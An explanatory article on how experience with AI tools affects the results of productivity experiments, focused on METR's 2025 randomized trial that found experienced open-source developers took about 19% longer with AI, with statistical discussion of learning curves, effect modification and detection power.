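# Learning curves and tool familiarity in AI productivity experiments

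## What these experiments measure and how experience can change the result

AI productivity experiments measure how access to an AI tool changes the speed, quantity or quality of people's work. They became more common after 2022, when chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models came into wide use. Their results differ, sometimes even in the direction of the effect. Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a small exercise in 56% less time with an AI assistant. In a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, experienced developers took 19% more time when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

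Those two trials differed in their tools, participants, and tasks, and in how much practice the participants had with AI. A first-time user and someone with a year of daily use may get quite different results from the same coding assistant. A single percentage combines the tool's contribution with the user's. Separating them takes a little statistics and careful arithmetic.

### Random assignment and the average effect

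In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign each person or task to one of two conditions, then compare the average outcomes. In most of the trials relevant here, the conditions are AI-allowed, where participants may use AI but don't have to, and AI-disallowed.

Every task has two possible completion times, one under each condition. Researchers can observe only one of them, because a person who has solved a problem cannot solve it afresh. Over many tasks, random assignment tends to balance the two groups in task difficulty, people's skill, and everything else, including factors nobody thought to record. The difference between the two groups' average times therefore estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference between the two possible times across the tasks in the trial.

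That average can hide large differences between tasks. If AI saves 40 minutes on half the tasks and adds 40 minutes to the other half, the average effect is zero even though AI changed the time spent on every task. The estimate also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, so a participant who never opens the tool still counts in the AI-allowed condition.

### Before-and-after comparisons with a control group

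Often a firm bought licences for some teams, or some developers chose to start using an assistant, so the tool was not assigned at random. Comparing adopters' output before and after can mislead because it may have been rising anyway, and so can comparing adopters with everyone else, since keen or able people may adopt first.

Difference-in-differences combines the comparisons by taking the change among adopters and subtracting the change over the same period in a control group that did not adopt. This removes any fixed gap between the groups and any shift that affects both equally. The method depends on parallel trends, which *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) states as the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Researchers cannot check this directly, so they usually look at whether the groups moved together in earlier periods,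 which *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) describes as evidence that the assumption is plausible.

Even the choice of units can change the sign of the estimate. Suppose adopters go from 20 finished tasks a week to 26, while the control group goes from 10 to 14. Adopters gained 6 tasks and the control group gained 4, so the estimated effect is plus 2 tasks a week. In percentage terms, adopters grew by 30% and the control group by 40%, so the estimate is negative. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, and that in most applications the estimate depends on which scale the analyst picks. A randomized trial does not require parallel trends on any scale.

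### Time, speed and output

Take a task that needs 100 minutes without AI, and apply "19%" to it in three ways.

| Reported effect | Minutes for the task with AI | Output per hour, as a ratio to work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more time (a 19% slowdown) | 119 | 0.84 |
| 19% less time (a 19% speedup) | 81 | 1.23 |
| 19% more output in the same hours | 84 | 1.19 |

The last row comes from dividing 100 by 1.19. The gap between the second and third rows is small here but grows quickly as output rises. Doubled output means 50% less time, and tenfold output means 90% less. The reduction in time can never exceed 100%, although an increase has no upper limit.

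Becker and colleagues define their effect as average time with AI allowed, divided by average time with AI disallowed, minus one. They admit in a footnote that calling this a "speedup" is a mild abuse of language, because the word properly refers to a rate. Their table of earlier work also mixes times and rates. It lists Peng and colleagues' result as "56% faster", which is a reduction in time, and one by Thomas Weber and colleagues as "65% faster", which Becker and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper as an increase in the rate at which programmers satisfied task requirements. Peng and colleagues' effect is the larger of the two despite the smaller percentage, because 56% less time is equivalent to about 127% more output per hour.

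An effect can also be stated as uplift. In a May note, METR (2026) defines uplift in time as the time a set of tasks takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If work shrinks from eight hours to six, the uplift in time is 1.33, while the speedup, measured as time saved, is 25%. Uplift in value differs from uplift in time, partly because people shift toward tasks that AI has made quicker.

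All these conversions assume that a unit of output stays the same. Counts of code changes may break that assumption, since a programmer with an assistant can write wordier code or split one change into three.

### Familiarity with the tool and with the task

"Experience" can mean familiarity with the tool or with the task, and the two can change the measured effect in opposite directions. Tool familiarity comes from practice with the AI system being tested, and includes knowing what to ask for, when to distrust the answer, and when to give up and do the work by hand. It mostly shortens the time a task takes with AI, so it raises the speedup. Task familiarity is knowledge of the job, such as the kind of problem or the particular codebase. It shortens the time the task takes without AI, which leaves less time for the tool to save.

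Suppose two developers have had the same amount of practice with an AI tool. One is new to a codebase and needs 150 minutes to fix a fault alone and 110 with AI, a 27% speedup. The other has maintained the codebase for years and needs 60 minutes alone but 75 with AI, a 25% slowdown, because they still have to describe the problem, wait, and check the answer.

There is some evidence that familiarity with the task and skill with the tool both matter. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew well, though they call the evidence moderate. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who gained from using it, but grades and prior knowledge did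 not. Participants with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. This result concerns skill, which practice may or may not produce, and studying, which differs from production work.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found a similar split. The few papers that discuss experience with AI tools report neutral to mostly positive associations with productivity. Those that discuss experience as a developer tend to find larger gains for juniors but disagree about seniors. Perhaps they disagree partly because "senior" describes developers who usually have high task familiarity but may have either a lot of tool familiarity or almost none.

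Either kind of familiarity can raise or lower the measured speedup. Experts can spot a wrong answer faster than beginners, which speeds up their work with AI. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that heavy AI use erodes a person's ability to work unaided, which would increase the measured speedup by making the person slower without the tool.

### A learning curve in numbers

A common formula for improvement with practice is the power law

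T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

where T(n) is the time the nth task takes, T(1) is the time for the first, and b sets how fast the person learns. Each doubling of practice multiplies the time by the same factor, 2^(−b). If a doubling cuts the time by 10%, that factor is 0.9 and b is about 0.152.

A hypothetical worker takes 100 minutes per task without AI. The first task with AI takes 130 minutes, and each doubling of practice cuts the time by 10%. The first eight AI tasks then take roughly 130, 117, 110, 105, 102, 99, 97 and 95 minutes, an average of about 107.

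With the same worker and tool, a trial could find a slowdown, no effect or a speedup, depending on how many AI tasks it included. A trial with eight AI tasks from this worker would show a 7% slowdown. One with 14 would find almost no effect, because the time lost on the early tasks and the time saved on the later ones nearly cancel out. A longer trial would show an overall speedup, and by task 32 the worker needs about 77 minutes, which is a 23% speedup on that task.

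Learning also becomes harder to detect as the curve flattens. Between tasks 33 and 40, this worker improves by only about two minutes, which ordinary variation between tasks would hide. Yet the worker improves by a further 10% between task 32 and task 64. The absence of a trend in a short study of moderately practised people therefore does not show that they have finished learning.

The numbers are only an illustration. Under the power law, the predicted time keeps falling toward zero, but real tasks take some minimum time. The law also fits averages over many people better than it fits individuals, whose progress often looks more like an exponential curve that levels off sooner. Someone who extrapolated from the first eight tasks to the 32nd could be far off, depending on which curve they chose.

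### When inexperience is a confound

Strictly, inexperience is not a confound in the invented trial, although people who doubt a measured slowdown often call it one. A confound is a factor mixed up with the cause under study, so that its effect is mistaken for the effect of that cause. In this trial, the same worker does the tasks in both conditions, and a coin toss decides which task goes in which condition. Apart from random noise, 7% is the right answer for that person on those tasks at that time.

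Inexperience is an effect modifier, a trait that changes the size of the effect without biasing the comparison. It does limit conclusions about practised users. The trial has internal validity (access to AI caused the difference) but restricted external validity (the result may not carry over to other people, tasks or settings). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends including this restriction in the claim by naming the population, comparison and study period. For the invented worker, the claim would be that permission to use AI raised completion time by 7% compared with no AI over a first-time user's first eight AI tasks. Any statement about later tasks needs more evidence.

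The literature uses "confounder" more loosely than this. Wittig and colleagues collected 44 "confounding variables" from studies of coding assistants, 21 of them from the METR paper. Some, such as the accuracy of the AI's output, are properties of the treatment. Becker and colleagues use "confounders" for features of their set-up that "may introduce biases, or limit the external validity", so the term covers both biased estimates and correct estimates that may not apply to other people or settings. A biased estimate needs correcting, but if an estimate is correct for beginners, finding the effect for experienced users takes a second measurement.

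Surgeons debated how experience affects trial results long before programmers did. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Cook, 2009) describes a frequent complaint that comparing a new operation with a standard one is "unfair" because surgeons have done the standard one many more times. After a trial of stomach cancer surgery found more complications with a newer technique, critics replied that the surgeons were still learning it. *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* (Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples, 2016) warns that a trial run before performance settles may distort the operation's true impact. Whether it does depends on which impact the trial is meant to measure, since patients treated while surgeons are still learning an operation are affected by that inexperience.

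Researchers can test for effect modification by adding an interaction term to their analysis:

log T = α + β₁A + β₂X + β₃(A × X)

Here A is 1 when AI is allowed, and X is 1 when the person has prior practice. The proportional change in time is exp(β₁) − 1 for beginners and exp(β₁ + β₃) − 1 for practised users, so β₃ captures the difference between them. The experiment randomizes only A. If practised users gain more, they may also be younger, keener, or working on easier code, so β₃ alone cannot show that practice made the difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed to estimate an interaction such as β₃ at about four times that for a main effect.

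Inexperience can become a confound when a study compares groups that were not randomly assigned. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its AI model Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, with Claude itself judging success. Comparing users within the same narrow tasks cut the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls for model, use case and country brought it to about 4. Anthropic notes that the gap could come from learning, from differences in the kind of people who sign up early, or from people who got nothing out of Claude having left before they could be counted.

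Comparing results from different years raises the same problem, and the technology also changes. Cook distinguishes a technology learning curve, as the technique improves, from each surgeon's personal curve. With AI, both are steep. METR's early 2025 estimate was 19% more time with AI. Its February update (METR, 2026) also gave a later estimate, an 18% speedup among ten of the original developers, with an interval that still included a slowdown. By then the models had improved, the developers had more practice, the pay was lower, and people had begun holding back certain tasks. The difference between the two estimates reflects all of these changes.

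Pooling studies does not isolate the effect of experience. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) added programming studies from 2022 to 2025 to a running average in order of publication. The average settled at 0.331 standard deviations and did not rise as models improved. The paper suggests that neither model capability nor AI literacy may be the main driver of gains. That seems premature to me, because a running average keeps every old study and so responds slowly to new ones. Participants and tasks also change from year to year, and harder tasks in later studies could offset gains from better tools or more practised users.

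### Who had practised, for how long, and on which tasks

A study's result is much easier to interpret if we know who had practised with the tool before measurement began, and whether practised and unpractised people ended up in different comparison groups. Researchers who run these trials find this hard to establish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes interviews that Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) conducted with 16 of them for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. The interviewees reported uneven AI literacy and user baselines that kept shifting while the models changed.

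How long people had to adapt, both before and during the study, also matters. Hours of use or the number of completed tasks measure this better than dates, because a six-month-old account may have been used every day or for only three questions. In the invented example, the worker's fifth AI task still shows a slowdown whether it comes on the first day or in the second month.

The choice of tasks also affects the result, partly through participants' familiarity with the tool and with the work. Practice at drafting emails with a chatbot may do little for someone repairing a large codebase, and people who already know that codebase well have less time to save. If participants choose which tasks to submit and leave out those they would hate to do without AI, the trial can correctly estimate the effect for every task it includes and still miss the tasks where AI helps most.

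## The early 2025 METR trial of experienced open-source developers

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 to find out how much AI tools sped up skilled programmers in their ordinary work. It wanted to know partly because a large speedup would be an early sign that AI could accelerate AI research. In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues timed the programmers on jobs they already wanted to do, in code they had worked on for years. Earlier trials had often used small, self-contained exercises, while studies of real work had counted lines of code or finished changes.

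### From task list to finished code

The 16 participants were regular contributors to open-source projects, and most had programmed for over a decade. On average, they had worked for five years on the code repository they used in the trial and had made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The repositories were on average about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It didn't offer bonuses for finished tasks because they might have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

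Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed real work on the repository, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and broke up large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and how long without it.
3. METR flipped a simulated coin to make the task AI-allowed or AI-disallowed.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project. Another contributor typically reviewed it and could ask for changes.
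5. The developer reported the active time spent before and after the review. The sum of the two is the completion time.

On AI-allowed tasks, developers picked their own tools, mostly Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window, autocomplete, and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. They mostly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied subscriptions and a short live training session, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. On AI-disallowed tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could use search engines.

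Because developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, they could not choose easier tasks for one condition or cut the AI-allowed work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

### How the data give 19%

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(F) + ε

T is the completion time, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 when AI is allowed and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. As in the earlier formula, exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change in time, but here it compares tasks with the same forecast. *Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025) gives a simpler version in which the actual time is the forecast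 multiplied by a constant for the condition and a random "fudge factor".

The regression includes developers' forecasts of how long each task would take because the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and a few long ones landing in one condition could swamp any effect of AI. The forecasts were fairly informative, with correlations of about 0.6 with actual times. Developers made them before each task was randomly assigned, so the condition could not influence them, and including them reduces noise without adding bias. This holds even if the forecasts are wrong on average, since a developer who underestimates every task by a third does so equally in both conditions.

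Developers took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. On the logarithmic scale, β is about 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.08, so the estimate is slightly more than two standard errors from zero. The true slowdown could have been trivial or twice as large as the estimate. An interval that allowed for the small number of developers was somewhat wider, which matters because the lower end was already close to zero.

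A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, larger than the regression's 19%. By chance, the coin flips assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI-allowed condition. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed tasks. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but it exaggerates the slowdown. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, about 1.09, gives roughly 1.22, close to the regression's 1.19. The remaining difference may come from the regression's use of logarithms, which gives a few very long tasks less influence than they have in an ordinary average.

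Other checks changed the size of the estimated slowdown but did not reverse it. Self-reported times could be wrong, so Becker and colleagues also used the length of the screen recordings, which gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from self-reports on the same tasks. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, and the main analysis assigned them the average review time for their condition. When the researchers instead added an hour of review to the unreviewed tasks in one condition and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

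### Task order and spillover

Recht doubts that any regression can produce a precise estimate from this design. Developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, and one task can affect the next. If developers saved their AI-disallowed tasks for mornings when they felt fresh, the AI-allowed tasks would take longer even if the tool didn't slow them down. Someone who explores part of the code with AI on Monday may also finish an AI-disallowed task in the same part faster on Tuesday.

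The objection is fair because random assignment balances the tasks but doesn't control what developers do afterwards. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of developers ordering their work this way, but acknowledge they cannot rule it out. Still, spillover could push the estimate in either direction, and nobody has shown that it pushed strongly toward a slowdown.

Recht also objects that the model assumes the same effect for every developer. This seems less serious, because a regression of this kind can estimate an average effect even when individuals differ. The researchers also estimated the effect separately for each developer and found a slowdown for 75% of them, though these estimates are rough because each person did only about 15 tasks.

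Recht would accept a plain report of the average times in each condition, with their standard deviations. But that comparison shows a 34% slowdown. Removing the statistical model would make the result noisier and the measured slowdown larger.

### What developers and experts expected

Almost everyone involved expected AI to save time. The table applies each average prediction to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

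| Estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 |

The experts were 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists. They read a description of the study's design, the repositories and the developers' experience with AI, and METR paid them more for more accurate forecasts. Becker and colleagues also report that individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. The economists' predictions ran from 80% less time to 82% more. None of the machine-learning specialists predicted a slowdown, and their forecasts ranged from 89% less time to no change.

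The trial is much stronger evidence that these predictions were wrong than that the slowdown was exactly 19%. The developers' forecast of 24% less time is more than five standard errors from the measured effect, and the experts' average forecasts are even further from it. Even if the true slowdown was close to zero, the forecasts were badly wrong for this setting.

The developers' estimate after the study is more surprising, since by then they had done the work. They may have misjudged AI's effect partly because a developer who spends two hours fixing a bug with AI has no direct way to know that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. They also answered a different question than before the work, when they had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Afterwards, they gave a single figure for AI's effect across all their tasks. An overall impression from memory is probably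 less accurate than an estimate made right after each task, though only a large error would turn a 19% slowdown into a 20% speedup.

Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. Some said working with AI felt easier, while another noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed can fully explain this. A developer could reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring, but the trial was not designed to measure that benefit.

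The developers had some idea of which tasks suited AI, but they misjudged the break-even point. The slowdown shrank steadily as the speedup they had forecast rose, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a speedup of at least 33%.

That mistake could have caused part of the slowdown. AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down would have stopped using it, and there should have been little or no slowdown on average. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes. METR referred back to the same mistake in February 2026, when it warned that some developers' reports of very high speedups might be unreliable.

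### Where the time went

METR paid people with programming experience to label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of roughly ten seconds. These recordings covered about 29% of the total working time. After removing recordings with technical faults, cheating or large mismatches with the reported time, the researchers were left with 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. On a task of 119 minutes, that would be about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent on prompts. Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time, and one said he went on Twitter while the AI was working.

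Shares of time can mislead here because the AI-allowed tasks took longer overall. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, adjusts for this and finds that developers spent roughly equal time in the two conditions on testing, debugging and managing the development environment. On that reading, AI saved some time on research and coding, but prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than it saved.

The recordings give an incomplete picture of the slowdown. The labellers started with shorter videos, which took less work to process, so Newman reports that the chart is missing many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. If, in the worst cases, developers spent an hour on failed attempts and then went back to working manually, the labelled sample would understate that kind of loss. One developer described such a case, saying he "wasted at least an hour" on an AI attempt before discarding all of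 its changes.

The recordings are more useful for checking whether developers followed the rules. Developers used no AI on about 16% of the labelled AI-allowed tasks, which the rules permitted. The labellers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of AI-disallowed tasks. Both make the two conditions more alike, so they would normally shrink a measured effect.

Taking part in a study may have changed how people worked. Developers knew which condition they were in and that someone might watch the video. Several said they sometimes used AI more than was productive because of the experiment. Newman counts 70 tasks by developers who described their AI use as normal, 119 by those who were "experimenting", and 57 by those who used as much AI as possible. The normal-use group had a smaller slowdown than the others, but still no speedup. Becker and colleagues see no clear effect in these comparisons,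 and the groups are small.

### Familiar code and unreliable output

For roughly the second half of the tasks, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5. They also rated how much documentation or other reference material they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had a lot of experience and on tasks where they needed little outside material.

The developers' comments suggest why. One had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone records a change, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that their own project contained a particular testing function. In both cases, the tool supplied knowledge the developer lacked. A maintainer working on a specialised part of the code already had the knowledge the work required, and said there was "no way agent mode can do better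 than me".

Becker and colleagues are right to call this evidence only moderate, because the trial did not randomly assign task familiarity. A developer's most familiar tasks may also lie in the oldest or most intricate part of the code, where AI would struggle regardless of who used it. The researchers also chose the cut-off to make the high- and low-experience groups roughly equal in size, and they warn that the trial was too small to test many such comparisons reliably.

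Familiarity also involves knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer explained that a line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. He knew what data would pass through that code, information the model lacked. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. A person with five years on the project uses such tacit knowledge without effort, but has to turn it into instructions before an AI tool can use it.

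The size of the repositories probably made this worse. Developers described the AI editing unrelated parts of the code and failing on very large files. This evidence comes from their comments and from comparisons with other studies, in which people often built something small from scratch, so it is hard to separate how much large codebases contributed to the slowdown from how much the developers' expertise in them did.

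Unreliable suggestions also took up developers' time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they still had to request and inspect the ones they rejected. They also spent time on the code they accepted. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% often made major changes to it. These projects had strict rules on style, tests and documentation, so code that ran correctly could still need a lot more work.

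A separate experiment fits this account. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted a small set of the trial's tasks without human help. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. If the tools in the trial had similar weaknesses, a developer could receive code that looked nearly complete and then spend a long time bringing it up to the project's standard.

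### Which tasks entered the trial

The developers supplied all the tasks and described them as standard work for their projects, but the two-hour guideline made the tasks smaller than usual. One developer said they were "sampled from the small end" of his normal work. The trial also left out parts of the job such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

It isn't obvious which way this changed the result. AI tends to do better on short, well-defined tasks, so including more of them could have made the tools look better. However, experts do such tasks quickly, which leaves less time to save. Longer tasks may give AI more opportunities both to help and to make mistakes. The trial has too little data on long tasks to settle the question.

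Developers may have done more work on each task when AI was allowed, such as adding tests or handling more unusual cases, but this looks like a poor explanation for the slowdown. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks had smaller slowdowns than the rest, although this comparison relies on their own reports. Relative to the forecast size of the task, developers wrote 47% more code with AI allowed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily better.

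Unfinished tasks could have caused a more serious bias. Suppose developers gave up on hard tasks only when they couldn't use AI. The AI-disallowed tasks they finished would then be easier than the AI-allowed ones, and the comparison would show a slowdown that AI had not caused.

Developers left thirteen tasks unfinished, seven with AI disallowed and six with AI allowed, because they ran out of time or failed to keep their commitments. The slowdown was 21% among developers with no unfinished tasks and 42% among those who finished all their AI-disallowed tasks. These subsets are too small for the difference between them to mean much, but neither result suggests that the missing tasks caused the slowdown.

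Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks. Eleven proved too hard, five no longer mattered, and three had already been solved by someone else. The developers said the ban on AI had not influenced these decisions, and Becker and colleagues agreed after reviewing the tasks by hand. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since whether a task is too hard can depend on which tools are allowed. The 136 to 110 split among completed tasks also leaves some doubt. A fair coin would produce an imbalance at least that large about one time in ten, so chance is a good explanation, but the same split could result if developers abandoned a few AI-disallowed tasks without reporting it.

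Selection may also have occurred before developers listed any tasks, because those who depended heavily on AI had a reason to refuse a study that would take it away for half their work. Becker and colleagues heard no such objection during recruitment, though one participant said afterwards that he would probably not join again for this reason. The problem became much more serious when METR repeated the trial later in 2025.

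### How far the result extends

Becker and colleagues include a table of conclusions that the trial does not support, such as that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other fields. The trial also does not rule out better results with more skilled prompting, tools that use more computing power per task, or developers who have much more practice. The researchers think even the same tools could substantially speed up work on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

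METR worried from the start that people would read the slowdown as proof that AI tools were generally useless (METR, 2025). It had recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one or two hours. Both findings can be true, because a model may solve a self-contained problem that would take a newcomer two hours and still slow down someone who maintains the surrounding code.

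Developers in the trial did most of the work in February and March 2025, using models that are now almost two years old. They mainly worked alongside the AI on one change at a time. During the rest of 2025, open-source developers increasingly adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work for longer on their own. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, though it considered its newer data very weak evidence of how much more.

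## Was the METR slowdown caused by inexperience with AI tools?

Soon after METR published its result, readers argued that AI had slowed the developers down because they were still learning to use it. Willison (2025), a software engineer who writes about AI tools, suggested that AI-assisted programming has a much steeper learning curve than most people expect. On this view, the 19% slowdown is temporary and disappears as developers gain practice with the tools.

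The developers' backgrounds partly support the objection. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, where they did most of their AI work in the study. Directing an agent that edits files across a million lines of code is a different skill from asking a chatbot programming questions, and someone with hundreds of hours of chatbot practice can have no experience with agents.

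The training was also basic. Developers had a 30-minute call that covered both Cursor and the study's record-keeping. METR considered them trained once they could start the agent, give it a file, ask for a change, accept it and undo it. Those skills are enough to operate the tool, but they don't include knowing when to distrust the output or give up on it. During the trial METR emailed tips to some developers, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files, so at least a few still weren't using simple techniques.

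Gergely, in *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, supports the inexperience objection with responses from about 200 software engineers. Engineers with no more than six months' experience using AI tools were more likely to view them negatively. But non-users often said they had tried the tools and stopped because the results disappointed them, so the long-term users may be the people AI suited from the start.

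Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied to Willison. His best argument is that some earlier studies found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of the tools they used, so inexperience alone can't explain why METR found a slowdown. Inexperience could still have combined with other causes. For example, losing 20 minutes to clumsy prompting would slow down a maintainer who had only ten minutes to save, but a beginner on an unfamiliar exercise where AI saves an hour would still finish sooner.

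Rush also pointed out that METR had told the expert forecasters about the developers' experience, and they still predicted large speedups. The briefing even understated that experience, giving the share who had used Cursor as 25%. This suggests that few people expected a steep learning curve before they saw the result. But the forecasts are poor evidence of how steep the curve is, since the same experts were badly wrong about the slowdown.

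Willison accepted Rush's warning against explaining the whole result with one factor. He said the developers' familiarity with their own repositories stood out most to him, which is familiarity with the task and has little to do with practice at using AI.

### METR's tests for a learning effect

To look for signs of inexperience, Becker and colleagues first compared developers who had used a tool before with those who had not. AI slowed the two groups by similar amounts, whether the prior experience was with Cursor, chatbots or GitHub Copilot, an assistant best known for autocompleting code.

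This counts a little against the objection, but the groups were tiny, with about seven developers who had used Cursor before and nine who had not. The chatbot comparison is close to useless because 93% of the 16 developers had chatbot experience, which leaves about one without it. Someone who had used Cursor for a few hours also counted as having prior experience. METR could not randomly assign prior experience, so the two groups also differed in their repositories and habits.

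Becker and colleagues also tested whether developers improved during the trial. If developers were learning quickly, their first few AI-allowed tasks should have gone worst, and excluding those tasks should have reduced the slowdown. Excluding up to the first eight for each developer gave similar slowdowns each time.

Excluding each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks, however, leaves little to analyse. According to the paper's task counts, only nine developers did more than eight, so just 29 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks remain, and two people account for 12 of those. The invented worker from the first section, who improves by 10% with each doubling of practice, would average about 99 minutes over 15 AI tasks and 89 over the last seven, so dropping the early tasks would cut the average time by about 10%. But with 29 AI-allowed tasks compared with all 110 AI-disallowed ones, a measured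 19% slowdown would have a 95% interval from roughly a 7% speedup to a 53% slowdown, and learning at the invented worker's rate could easily go unnoticed.

Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, counting both the hours developers reported from before the trial and their time on AI-allowed tasks during it. The slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours. Hours of use measure practice better than a yes-or-no question does, because a developer's total grows from task to task.

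Developers who take longer on AI-allowed tasks accumulate hours of tool use faster, so those whom AI slows down may reach the higher-hour groups sooner. The prior hours also depend on developers' memory. The exit survey offered broad ranges, including one from 10 to 100 hours that spanned the 50-hour cutoff, although METR also discussed past use in interviews.

Finally, the slowdown might have come from using an unfamiliar editor. A developer with years of practice in another editor could lose time in Cursor however good the AI was. To check this, Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who used similar editors with and without AI, such as Cursor with AI and VS Code without it. Cursor is a modified version of VS Code and works almost identically when its AI features are off. These developers still had a 24% slowdown. The difference from the overall 19% slowdown could easily be due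 to chance, but if unfamiliar menus and shortcuts had caused most of the slowdown, it should have been much smaller in this group.

### How large a difference the trial could detect

None of these tests found a clear learning effect, but they could easily have missed one. METR gives the 95% interval for the overall slowdown as +2% to +39%. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate on the logarithmic scale, so the standard error is

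(ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.31 / 3.92 ≈ 0.079

Suppose half the tasks came from experienced users and half from new ones. Halving the data multiplies the standard error of each group's estimate by √2, and subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies it by √2 again. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the full sample, or about 0.158.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 0.158 ≈ 0.44 here. Since exp(0.44) is about 1.55, the ratio of AI-allowed to AI-disallowed time would have to be about 55% higher for new users than for experienced ones.

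The table shows what this means for three possible learning effects. Each pair averages out to a slowdown of roughly 19%.

| True effect for new users | True effect for experienced users | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30% slowdown | 9% slowdown | 20% |
| 42% slowdown | No effect | 60% |
| 48% slowdown | 5% speedup | 80% |

In the middle row, which is close to what the critics believe, new users account for the entire slowdown and experienced users lose no time. The comparison would still fail to detect the difference between the groups about two times in five. If practice only cut the slowdown from 30% to 9%, the comparison would fail to detect the difference four times in five.

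These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if all 246 tasks were independent. Tasks by the same developer share a repository, a working style and a level of skill with AI. This matters less for the average effect, since METR randomized individual tasks and each developer worked in both conditions. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they clustered the standard errors by developer. But each developer has a single level of prior experience, so a comparison based on it has about 16 independent observations.

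CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a set of exercises based on METR's data, suggests a hierarchical model to account for differences between developers, and raises the question of whether the effect of AI should also vary between them. If it does, the statistical power falls further. If the true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, for reasons unrelated to practice, the gap between seven experienced developers and nine new ones would have to be nearly 70% for a comparison to detect it reliably.

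### The developer with more than 50 hours

The original version of the paper reported one exception to the flat pattern. The only developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues said this made a high skill ceiling plausible, meaning that people might keep improving long after they had learned the basics. Willison quoted the passage in support of his theory.

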